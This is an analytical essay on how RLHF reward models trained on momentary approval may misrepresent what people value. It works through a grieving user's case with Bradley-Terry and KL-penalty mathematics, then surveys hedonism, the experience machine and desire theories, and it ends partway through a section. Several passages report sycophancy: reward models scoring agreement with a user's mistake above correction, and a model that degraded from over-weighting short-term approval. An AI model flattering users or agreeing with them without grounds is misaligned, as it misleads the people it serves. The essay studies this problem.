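# Why maximizing user satisfaction may misrepresent what people value

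## What a satisfaction rating measures and how a reward model learns from it

Companies that build AI assistants and image generators train them partly on human approval. People look at what a system has produced, often comparing two versions side by side, and record which they prefer. The developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what people picked. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn language models, which on their own only continue a text, into the assistants people now talk to. One worry is that RLHF may lead systems to offer fewer experiences that feel bad at the time but matter a great deal to the people who have them, such as mourning someone, struggling with a hard subject, or watching a play that leaves them shaken. This could happen if people tend to approve of whatever feels good at the moment of rating.

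Suppose a woman whose mother died three weeks ago writes to an assistant late one evening. She says she had started dialling her mother's number, as she did every Sunday, before she remembered. The assistant could quickly reassure her that what she feels is normal and will ease with time, that her mother would want her to be happy, and that an early night may help. Or it could talk about her loss, saying that a habit of so many years doesn't stop in three weeks and asking what she had been going to tell her mother tonight. The second reply will probably make her cry. We can't tell from these details which reply is better for her, because she may have cried all week and badly need the sleep.

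### Four things called satisfaction

Suppose the assistant reassures her and she presses the thumbs-up. Calling her satisfied could mean at least four things, and her click is good evidence for only one of them.

The user may have a pleasant feeling. For example, she may relax and find the evening bearable for ten minutes. This feeling is temporary, and she can have it without holding any opinion about the assistant.

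Approval of an output is a judgement about a piece of text. It often accompanies pleasant feeling, but people can have either without the other. They recommend films that devastated them, and she might weep over the reply that stays on the subject of the loss and still rate it highly. She might also find the reassurance soothing but a bit glib.

A fulfilled desire is different again, because it depends on what happens and not on how she feels about it. If she wanted to talk about her mother and the assistant turned the conversation to sleep, that desire went unmet, even if she is calm now. If she wants her mother's letters to reach her brother abroad, that desire is fulfilled when they arrive, whether or not anyone tells her.

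Satisfaction can also mean contentment with one's life, which survey researchers try to measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. A single message will hardly change it. A person in deep mourning can still sincerely judge that her life is good.

Satisfaction in the narrower sense is a favourable feeling or judgement about something one has received. It includes the pleasant feeling and the approval, but not fulfilled desire. Immediate approval is narrower still. It is a person's judgement of an output on receiving it, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Ratings record immediate approval, so a developer has to infer anything about the woman's feelings, desires or life from them, and that inference may be good or bad.

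### Who does the rating

The woman often doesn't rate anything. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which developers write guidelines about what counts as helpful, harmless and honest, and crowdworkers interpret those guidelines while choosing between pairs of replies. So the approval may come from a crowdworker who reads her message and guesses which reply a grieving stranger should get.

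Products also collect ratings from users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives the examples of thumbs-up buttons under chat replies and of image generators such as Midjourney, which show several pictures at once and log the one the user selects. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that ratings will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match what they already believe. (Sycophancy is agreement or praise that an AI system gives because it pleases the user, without adequate grounds.) In the case of grief, it is harder to say whose rating is more reliable. The bereaved woman has an interest in feeling better now, but she also knows whether the reassurance helped, while the crowdworker can only see whether it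 looks kind.

Much of a rater's opinion is lost when it is turned into data. A rater may prefer a bad reply because the alternative was worse, and if neither reply stays with the loss, the choice doesn't show whether anyone would have wanted one that did. Some teams ask how strongly the rater prefers one reply, on a scale of up to eight points, but then, as Lambert notes, reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. The resulting data is the same whether the rater found the preferred reply profound or only slightly less annoying than the other.

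Raters also disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early projects with trained labellers. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, and some is surely people wanting different things. Lambert illustrates what RLHF teaches with a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation and gets either a blunt answer or a warm one. Both answers are meant to get her through the presentation. The two replies to the bereaved woman reflect different views of what she needs, so raters have more to disagree about.

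### From choices to a score

No developer can put every possible reply in front of a person, so developers train a reward model to stand in for the raters. A reward model is a neural network that takes a message and a reply and returns a single number. The standard way of tying that number to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Call the reassuring reply A and the one that stays with the loss B, and write r_A and r_B for their scores:

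P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two replies have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap widens, the probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred approaches one. Because this probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to both scores does not change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero and cannot show that both replies are poor.

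Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the formula assigns to the reply the rater actually chose, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error, and adjusts the network to make the average error smaller. If a share p of raters choose A, the average error is lowest when the formula's probability equals p. Solving for the gap gives

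r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose 70% of raters pick reassurance. The score gap in its favour is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Different groups of raters could have produced that 0.85. Perhaps every rater would pick the reassuring reply seven times out of ten. Or perhaps 70% have never lost anyone close and would always choose the reassuring reply, while the other 30% have lost a parent and would always choose the one that keeps the focus on the loss. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases. Lambert lists how to treat such disagreement, as noise or as signal, among the field's open problems.

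Real reward models are less reliable than the formula suggests. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported that the models of that period matched human choices they had not trained on at most 60 to 75% of the time. Christian and colleagues found that ten later models, built for similar purposes, ranked the same words quite differently.

### From a score to a habit

The developer now trains the assistant to write replies that score well, with a brake attached. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the reason for the brake: without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. So the assistant's objective is its average score minus a penalty, and the penalty grows as the assistant drifts from the model it started as. Technically the drift is a Kullback-Leibler divergence,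 the average logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one. A number b sets how much the drift costs. The best possible solution has a simple form:

trained probability of a reply ∝ (starting probability) × exp(r/b)

With only two replies, the trained odds of reassurance equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/b). The gap r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so this factor equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/b. Suppose b is 0.25 and the starting model was equally likely to give either reply. Raters' odds of 7 to 3 are then raised to the fourth power, which gives odds of about 30 to 1, and the assistant reassures about 97% of the time. People who resemble the dissenting 30% of raters get reassurance almost as reliably as everyone else.

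Suppose the same raters return three months later and 60% of them choose the reply that stays with the loss. These figures are also invented. The gap becomes ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, and the same procedure produces an assistant that reassures about 16% of the time, even though 40% of the raters chose reassurance. The procedure exaggerates the preference for whichever reply the ratings favour. The later ratings may not deserve more trust than the earlier ones, since people can misremember or grow attached to whatever they happened to get.

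| Penalty b | Trained model reassures, if 70% of raters pick reassurance at once | Trained model reassures, if 40% pick it three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 16% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The assistant reproduces the raters' split only in the top row, which Xiao and colleagues show requires both a penalty of 1 and even starting odds. Their experiments used penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the bottom row is a realistic setting. They point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the assistant to give the majority's reply every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these training methods, calls this outcome "preference collapse", in which the assistant's replies get a high reward but vary little and don't reflect the minority's preference at all.

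The example's least realistic assumption is that the starting odds are even. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies from two small language models, the starting model very often favoured one reply overwhelmingly, possibly because the replies differed in length. A preference that strong can outweigh the ratings. If the starting model stays with the loss only one time in a hundred, training on the three-month ratings, with their 60% majority against reassurance, still produces an assistant that reassures about 95% of the time at b = 0.25, and a developer would be wrong to blame the raters for that.

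There is a further simplification. Reassurance is a whole family of possible replies, some graceful and some dreadful, and so is staying with the loss. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens to a family. Let s be the share of the starting model's replies that have some trait, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/b) over replies with the trait, m₀ the same average over replies without it, and Z the average over all replies. Then

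change in share = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

With the figures from the example, the general version gives the same change as before, about 47 percentage points, from 50% to 97%. It also shows that when the starting model nearly always does the same thing, s(1 − s) is close to zero and training has little effect. And because the exponential gives so much weight to very high scores, a few superb replies can decide the outcome for a family of replies whose average score is low. For example, one beautifully written reply about the Sunday calls might outweigh a hundred clumsy ones.

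The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, but at least one test has found an effect in the predicted direction. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40% of them, publicly available reward models scored agreement above correction on average. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The questions were factual, some of them trivia, and none involved a grieving user.

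### Three claims that can fail separately

The worry about the bereaved woman is right only if three claims are true. The first is that people value some negative experiences, meaning experiences that feel unpleasant while they last. The second is that immediate approval doesn't reflect that value. The third is that training on approval then changes what people receive. Each claim could be false while the others are true.

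The claim about value fails if the woman only wants the pain to stop and mourning is only a painful consequence of having loved someone. In that case, an assistant that reassures 97% of the time is kind to her, and the amplification is welcome.

Perhaps she does value it, and the ratings reflect that. People who have lost someone may readily give a high rating to a reply that lets them talk. If the invented 70% were 30%, the same calculation would give an assistant that stays with the loss 97% of the time, so training on immediate approval would strongly protect grief.

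The claim about training can be false even when the other two claims are true. A heavy penalty for drifting from the starting model, a starting model whose behavior is hard to change, or some other source of guidance could leave the assistant's replies mostly unchanged. The ratings would still misrepresent what the user values, but the error would stay in the dataset and do little harm.

Each claim also needs different evidence. A study showing that people seek out sad songs is evidence about what they value, but it doesn't show what they would click. Lower reward model scores for gloomy text are evidence about approval and can't establish that the text was worth having.

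### Approval is one signal among several

The claim about training has become harder to assess since the first chat assistants, because developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. They now also use language models to write example replies, criticise them and choose between them. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced and Lambert describes at length, people write a list of principles, and a model picks whichever of two replies better fits a principle from the list. A principle against hurrying bereaved people would produce training data favouring the reply that stays with the loss, even if no person had rated that reply. Rubrics are more specific. One model drafts a checklist for each prompt, another grades replies against it, and the grades serve as the reward. For mathematics and code, programs can check answers directly, so the reward need not depend on anyone's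 approval.

Price is a large part of the appeal of AI feedback. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one from an AI model costs less than a cent. The same book gives a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated data has little noise but a lot of bias. In the bereaved woman's case, a model acting as judge will apply the principle about grief consistently, but if it treats comforting text as good text, it will make that mistake every time, and no dissenting 30% will show up in the data.

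The leading companies don't disclose how much weight they still give human approval. According to Lambert, they continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they think it provides something that cheaper signals cannot. Training on this data can still do damage. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a deterioration in a model's behaviour to training that put too much weight on short-term preference signals.

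## The case for satisfaction as the aim or the measure

Someone who defends training on approval may be making either of two claims. One is a theory of well-being, on which the bereaved woman's life goes well to the extent that it feels good to her, or that she is content with it. The other is the practical claim that, whatever is good for her, she can judge it better than a company can, and her ratings are the most usable record of her judgement. A person can accept the practical claim without holding any theory of well-being, and someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can reject it.

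### Pleasure as a feeling and as an attitude

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain or displeasure. Physical pain is the best example in its favor. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, describes trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder that causes sudden bursts of agonizing pain without any injury or other sign of disease. Anyone would agree that this pain makes a life worse, even without knowing its further consequences. Hedonists think the same simple account covers everything else that is good or bad for a person. On their view, a Nobel Prize is good for the winner only because of the pleasure it leads to.

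Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, was a sensory hedonist. He thought that all pleasures share a felt quality of pleasantness, which varies in intensity and duration. But a backrub, a good novel and a friend's joke don't seem to have any feeling in common, so many philosophers have concluded that an experience is enjoyable only because the person likes or wants it. Roger Crisp, who defended hedonism in "Hedonism Reconsidered" (2006), argues against that conclusion, according to a review of *Reasons and the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A backrub and a novel might both feel good without feeling alike, just as red things and blue things are both coloured without sharing a shade.

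Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) instead develops attitudinal hedonism, which treats pleasure as an attitude towards something. The bereaved woman can be pleased that her mother lived to meet her grandchildren without feeling any glow or tingle. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a sensation counts as a pleasure on this account only because the person takes pleasure in having it, and her good depends on how intensely she holds the attitude. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that a pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests that Feldman should treat the attitude itself as having a feel.

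Sensory and attitudinal hedonists treat negative experiences differently. Sumner's leg muscles hurt badly after his first marathon, but he says he would have felt cheated without the pain, because it reminded him of what he had done. A sensory hedonist has to count that pain as bad for him, though his pride may outweigh it. An attitudinal hedonist can say that it wasn't bad for him, because he was pleased to have it. Sumner borrows a distinction between pain and suffering from the physician Eric Cassell. A person can welcome pain, which is only a sensation, but she can't be indifferent to suffering, because minding it is part of what suffering is. Two people might cry over the same photograph, one welcoming the sadness and the other suffering from it.

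### Contentment with a life

Sumner agreed with hedonists that nothing can make a person's life better or worse unless it affects her experience, but he based his own theory on people's satisfaction with their lives. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) explains where such a theory fits. Mental states include feelings, desires and judgements. Hedonists base well-being on feelings and desire theorists base it on desires, which leaves room for a theory based on a person's judgement of how her life is going. In the usual survey question, which the Happier Lives Institute quotes, people give that judgement on a scale from 0 to 10.

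Sumner counts satisfaction as well-being only if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed if it would survive learning the facts that matter by the person's own standards. A man who is delighted with his marriage because he doesn't know that his wife is unfaithful fails this condition. But each person decides how much truth she wants, so a widow who would rather not read her husband's old letters isn't necessarily worse off for leaving them unread. Satisfaction is autonomous if the person's standards are really her own and don't come from manipulation or indoctrination, which rules out the contentment of a woman who accepts very little because her family taught her from childhood to expect nothing. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues against this theory, mainly on the grounds that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism, in which someone with very low standards,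 freely held, would be doing well as long as she met them.

Grief is less puzzling under this view than under hedonism, since a person can be in deep mourning and still affirm her life.

### How hedonists explain valued pain

If only pleasure is good, it may seem odd that people value grief, hard study or tragic plays. Hedonists have two explanations. The unpleasant experience may bring pleasure later. A student who struggles with a proof enjoys understanding it, and a woman who cries over her mother's death may be able to laugh about her mother sooner. Or the person may enjoy an experience that includes pain, as people enjoy horror films. The woman might find it both painful and sweet to talk about her mother's Sunday calls. Many cases clearly fit one of these explanations, and many fit both.

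The case of Sigmund Freud is more awkward for hedonists. Hawkins (2016) takes it from the philosopher James Griffin in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. In his last illness, Freud refused painkillers because they dulled his thinking, although he had little time left for any later pleasure. A hedonist can reply that he enjoyed clear thought so much that it outweighed the torment. Perhaps he did, but the main evidence for this is that he refused the drugs. If a choice always proves that there was enough hidden pleasure to explain it, no choice could ever count against the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* makes a similar complaint about psychological hedonists, who hold that people are only ever motivated by pleasure. It argues that they have to defend this view by appealing to unconscious desires for which they have no proof.

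Attitudinal hedonism can also be too easy to defend. If valuing an experience is enough to count as taking pleasure in it, then every valued pain is a pleasure by definition, and we learn nothing about grief from the theory beyond what we assumed. Feldman's theory is flexible in other ways too. In one variant, the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether what the person is pleased about is true. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Feldman's hedonisms end up matching even the views of G. E. Moore, a famous opponent of hedonism.

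A hedonist doesn't have to argue like this. Hedonism about well-being is a theory of what is good for people, so people can want other things or make mistakes without contradicting it. Freud may have cared more about thinking than about his own good. The two explanations can also be tested as ordinary predictions. Researchers could ask mourners how they feel every day for a year and compare those who dwelt on the loss with similar people who kept busy. If those who dwelt on it felt no better overall, a hedonist would have to say that their grieving did them no good, however much they valued it. That position is coherent, but whether it's acceptable depends on what we make of a mourner who knows all this and still says she wouldn't want to be without her grief.

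### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism concerns pleasures based on nothing real. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes on their brains. In the version he published in 1989, they would also forget having chosen this. He asked whether they would plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. Refusing would make little sense if all that mattered were how life feels from the inside, so apparently something else matters too. The argument counts against any theory on which only mental states matter, including a life-satisfaction theory without Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed. It also bears on the reply that the woman's mother would want her to be happy,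 which might comfort her just as much if it were false.

Hawkins points out that the argument works only if people decide purely on the basis of their own good, which they may not. She would refuse the machine because inside it she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) identifies an ambiguity in the word "matters". Whether it rains today can matter to me, in the sense that I care about it, without rain being good for me in itself. Refusals of the machine show that people care about reality, but Nozick also needs to show that reality is good for them. His defenders can reply that this is the best explanation of why so many people care about reality for its own sake. That inference is weaker the more plausible the rival explanations are.

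One rival explanation is that people may turn down the experience machine just because of status-quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites research in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% swapped when given the chance.

In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the starting point. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and that they could now unplug or stay connected. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life, 13% when they were told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The last figure is hard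 to reconcile with a strong preference for reality, since choosing reality also meant being rich.

These results are weaker than they can look in summaries. The groups were small, and the 13% was three students out of 24. That figure is also not directly comparable to the large majorities who refuse Nozick's original offer, though commentators sometimes compare them, because the prison version makes reality miserable as well as changing the starting point. The 54% is a fairer comparison. The design is also a problem because, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, De Brigard's scenarios push people towards the machine if they are biased towards the life they have.

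In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. First-year philosophy and marketing students each read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 preferred reality. Another group read about a stranger called Boris, who has just discovered that he spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. He must now live permanently in either the machine or reality. Asked to choose what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and society, 54.5% of the students chose the machine.

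Status-quo bias appears to explain only part of the change from 16% to about 55%. In the breakdown in *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), rewriting the scenario to remove distractions made a difference of 16 percentage points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself made 12. Giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality, the step aimed most directly at the status quo, made another 12, less than a third of the total change.

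Rowland saw a different problem with the Boris story. Boris's life is much more enjoyable in the machine, so people who value both reality and pleasure might recommend the machine just because it offers so much pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for him. Participants could not answer "it makes no difference", which the encyclopedia article criticizes as a serious mistake. But Rowland had asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 gave an explanation of that kind. The article's other criticism is harder to answer. If choosing reality doesn't make Boris less happy, anyone who thinks there's even a small chance that reality matters should choose it, so the choice doesn't show how much people value reality.

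| Scenario | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer (Weijers) | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already in the machine, real life rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 10% |
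| Reworded offer, made to online participants (Weijers) | 42% |
| The same offer, after all family and friends have plugged in (Weijers) | 68% |

The last two rows suggest that much of people's apparent attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. Most participants thought it best to enter a machine if everyone they loved had already entered their own, even though they would meet only simulations there.

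When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world. A comforting chatbot is more like the pill than the tank. The encyclopedia author thinks the pill raises a different question, which is whether feelings should suit a person's situation. For someone in mourning, that may be the more relevant question.

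After these experiments, nobody should treat the machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. Changing the wording shifts answers by tens of percentage points, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, names risk aversion as another possible influence. Philosophers don't seem much better at the task, since in one study their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's. But evidence that a bias affects the refusals doesn't show that pleasure is the only good, and Weijers concludes that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence either way. Surveys like these can show what people care about and how firmly, but hedonists and their critics both need a further argument to establish what is good for people.

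Sumner has an argument that doesn't depend on tanks. If you found out that your friends' affection was an act, you'd probably be hurt and angry, which is hard to explain if all you wanted was for things to seem a certain way. He suggests keeping the hedonist's emphasis on enjoyment but requiring its object to be real, so that to enjoy a game of tennis you must actually be playing tennis. He admits he hasn't developed this into a full theory.

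### Trusting people's own ratings

The practical case for using satisfaction as a measure doesn't depend on which theory of well-being is correct. A bereaved user knows whether she has cried all week, what her mother was like, and whether her sister is asleep in the next room, and she can draw on all of this when she judges a reply. The developer has only her message, and would need those facts to apply even the correct theory of well-being.

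People also value running their own lives for its own sake. Griffin, whom Sumner quotes, imagines a "personal despot" who could give him better experiences than he could arrange for himself. He would still rather be his own master, at least as long as the despot's record wasn't much better than his own, so he doesn't value control above everything else. Even so, his preference is hard to reconcile with hedonism. Sumner complains that classical hedonists override people's authority over their own good, because they decide in advance that everyone must prefer the more pleasurable feeling, or must not care whether an enjoyable experience is real. Someone who defends ratings out of respect for users' judgement can't consistently disregard users who say they want something other than pleasure.

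Ratings also have practical advantages. A click takes a second and costs the developer almost nothing when a user volunteers it. Developers can also check ratings to a limited extent, by testing whether a reward model predicts choices it wasn't trained on. There is no comparable test for whether a reply was profound, unless people first agree on who should judge. Even a developer who relies mainly on AI feedback will probably check it against human judgements.

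The most serious argument for satisfaction is that it gives users some check on developers' power. Suppose a developer decides that mourners ought to face their loss, and writes this into the principles that guide training. That might be good advice for most people, but a few employees would have decided how a model speaks to millions of grieving strangers, and a woman who badly needed reassurance would have no way to push back. Some paternalism, meaning overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, may be justified, but ratings at least give her a way to object.

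Ratings give a user less power than this argument suggests. She can't choose a reply she wasn't offered, and if she's in the minority, training may nearly erase her preference. So the argument supports ratings best where users rate for themselves and the assistant can treat different users differently.

People can also give high ratings to things that make them sad. They praise tragedies and choose sad songs on purpose, and a five-star rating for *King Lear* doesn't mean the play cheered anyone up. If mourners judged replies as theatregoers judge plays, a reply that stays on the subject of their loss could be rated very highly. But a theatregoer has chosen to see a tragedy and judges it after it ends. A chat user can rate every reply as it arrives, which is more like rating *Lear* scene by scene, and the scene in which Gloucester is blinded might get a lower rating than the whole play.

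### A moment and a life

For the same reason, a hedonist can object to training on immediate approval. Weijers told Medical Xpress, in *Don't worry, be happy* (2013), that people wrongly imagine a hedonist as someone who pursues immediate gratification with no thought for the consequences. An hour of pleasure next month counts as much as an equally intense hour now. Silverstein puts this formally: a person's well-being over a period is the sum of her well-being at each moment in it. If w(t) is how well her life is going at time t, then between times t₁ and t₂ her well-being is

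W = ∫ w(t) dt, taken from t₁ to t₂

Suppose the reassuring reply lifts the woman's mood to +2 for half an hour, but she then lies awake for four hours at −2. Her total is 1 − 8, or −7. The reply that focuses on the loss puts her at −4 for an hour, and then she sleeps for three and a half hours at 0, for a total of −4. With these invented numbers, a hedonist could prefer the reply that made her cry, even if it never gave her any pleasure. If the reassurance had let her sleep instead, its total would be +1, and the hedonist would prefer reassurance. A rating taken in the first half hour would probably favour reassurance in both cases.

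Philosophers have long suspected that people who aim directly at pleasure get less of it, which they call the paradox of hedonism. Buscicchi (2021), in *The nature, value and paradoxes of pleasure*, concludes that this is a practical problem and doesn't damage hedonism as a theory. The problem could still arise for a developer whose assistant tries to please people with every message.

On Sumner's view, the objection is partly that a thumbs-up isn't a judgement about a life. The woman may also lack relevant information, since she might never have seen the other reply. If an assistant has comforted her in the same way every night for months, it may have shaped her standards for a good reply, in which case her approval is less clearly her own.

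People who hold only the practical claim have the most reason to keep collecting ratings. But their argument relies on what users know, which depends on when someone asks them. That night, the woman knows better than anyone how the reply made her feel, but not yet how she will sleep or whether by Sunday she'll wish she had talked about her mother.

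## The view that people's considered desires matter, not their momentary approval

Suppose that by Sunday the woman wishes she had talked about her mother, even though she has slept well all week and feels better overall than she would have after the harder conversation. A hedonist has to say that the reassuring reply was good for her. Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, or would want under better conditions. They can disagree with the hedonist, because she may have wanted that conversation more than an easy week.

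People want many things besides feelings, and Heathwood (2015) notes in *Desire-Fulfilment theory* that standard versions of the theory don't require people to feel fulfilled to benefit from getting what they want. Someone who wants to know how her mother died gets what she wants when the doctor tells her, though the news may be very painful. Desire theorists can therefore say that a negative experience was worth having without claiming that it was secretly pleasant.

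### Which desires count

Counting every desire would include some whose fulfillment doesn't benefit the person who has them. In "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best," an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit finding out. It isn't plausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better.

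Parfit therefore considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He illustrates it with an exile who can't contact his children and never learns what happens to them. On this theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's own life goes no worse. But if the children fail because of how he raised them, his life does go worse, because he wanted to be a good parent and wasn't.

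Similarly, the woman's wish that her mother hadn't suffered is about her mother's life, and her wish to have been a good daughter is about her own life. If she had in fact neglected her mother, a reply assuring her she did everything she could might comfort her without giving her what she wanted.

Desire theorists also leave out things that people want only as a means to something else. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player to hear the Pixies, where only hearing the band counts. If the woman wants reassurance only because she thinks it will help her sleep, a reply that reassures her but leaves her awake does not benefit her.

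### Desires for a moment and desires for a life

Even if we count only desires about one's own life, adding up the fulfilled ones leads to strange results. Parfit imagines someone injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, you have a lifetime's supply, and you suffer only if you go an hour without it. Your preference not to be an addict is fairly mild, since the main inconvenience is carrying the drug around.

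Suppose the craving has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Every day you fulfil the craving and frustrate the wish, so in a year the total rises by

365 × (10 − 2) = 2,920

Parfit calls a theory summative if it judges how well your life goes by adding up your fulfilled desires. He imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy because the drug is plentiful, though taking it gives you no pleasure. Summative theories imply that whoever injected you did you a large favour, which is hard to believe.

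The obvious fix of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have would imply that agony isn't bad for her. A person in agony has a very strong desire to be out of that state, but she would also rather not have that desire, so the revised theory would ignore it.

Parfit's solution is to count only global desires, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The craving for this morning's dose is a local desire. You already took all those daily cravings into account when you decided you didn't want to be an addict, so we don't need to count them again.

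An assistant could create a milder version of this problem. If a user came to crave reassurance every night and the assistant supplied it, the user could give a thumbs-up each time. Under a summative theory, the assistant would have fulfilled hundreds of desires, even if the user would rather not depend on it.

The comparison with addiction is limited, though, because the bereaved woman's wish for relief comes from her mother's death, not from an assistant. Parfit's reason for setting local desires aside also assumes that she took them into account when she formed her considered ones. Someone who decided years ago to face grief directly may have had no idea what the third week of it is like.

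The Happier Lives Institute argues that the global desire theory is indistinguishable from the life-satisfaction theory. If that's right, asking a user how her life is going would come closer to what Parfit had in mind than asking her to rate a single reply.

### Wanting to want something else

People also have desires about their own desires. In a 1971 paper, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made these central to his account of what a person is. An addict who wants the drug may also want that desire not to determine what they do. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. He distinguishes it from merely wanting to have a desire. A therapist might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand her patients, without wanting to take the drug. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that an addict who forms no second-order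 volition, for or against the drug, is a "wanton" with respect to the addiction.

The bereaved woman may want relief tonight and also not want to be someone who feels nothing when her mother dies. That second wish is about her feelings, but it becomes a second-order volition if she also wants her loyalty to her mother, rather than her longing for relief, to determine how she spends these weeks. The two wishes needn't conflict, since she can take some comfort tonight and still mourn for a year.

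Second-order desires are not always wiser. Heathwood describes a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he takes a boring and exhausting job to punish himself. A daughter who thinks she visited too rarely might want to suffer and disapprove of her own wish to feel better. An assistant that always sided with her second-order desires would help her punish herself.

### What a click can show

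A choice between two replies is decent evidence that someone wants relief, and poor evidence about whether she wants to avoid going numb. Suppose, as before, that 70% of mourners choose reassurance. Half of them want relief tonight more than anything, and 95% of that half choose reassurance, compared with 45% of the rest. Half also have a settled wish not to become numb, and 65% of them choose reassurance, compared with 75% of those without that wish. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a mourner has a desire, given that she chose reassurance, is

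P(desire given choice) = P(choice given desire) × P(desire) / P(choice)

For relief, this is 0.95 × 0.5/0.7, or 68%, up from 50% before she clicked. For the wish not to become numb, it is 0.65 × 0.5/0.7, or 46%, so we have learned almost nothing about that wish from her click.

The 65% and the 75% are made up, but there's a reason to expect such figures to be close to each other. One kind message doesn't make anybody numb, so even a woman who cares a great deal about mourning properly can accept it. Her wish is about the next few months, but when she clicks, she is comparing only two short pieces of text. If she rated hundreds of replies, small differences could add up to a clear pattern. But a developer could interpret that pattern only after learning some other way which users had the wish, and an ordinary reward model is trained on the pooled choices of many people.

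Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference only ranks one option above another, and that people usually construct it from reasons and values the ranking leaves out. Two women might both prefer a reassuring reply, one because she's exhausted and the other because she finds the alternative intrusive. To predict what either would want next month, a developer would need to know why she chose it.

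Raters are usually asked to judge whether a reply is good of its kind, for example by how well it follows the instructions, rather than what would be good for the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these judgements can guide a system in the context where people made them, but don't show what someone wants across contexts or over a long period.

### What an informed self would want

People's wishes can be mistaken or impulsive, so many desire theorists ask what a person would want under better conditions. A considered desire is one she has after reflecting with relevant information. In the most demanding version of the view, it is what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

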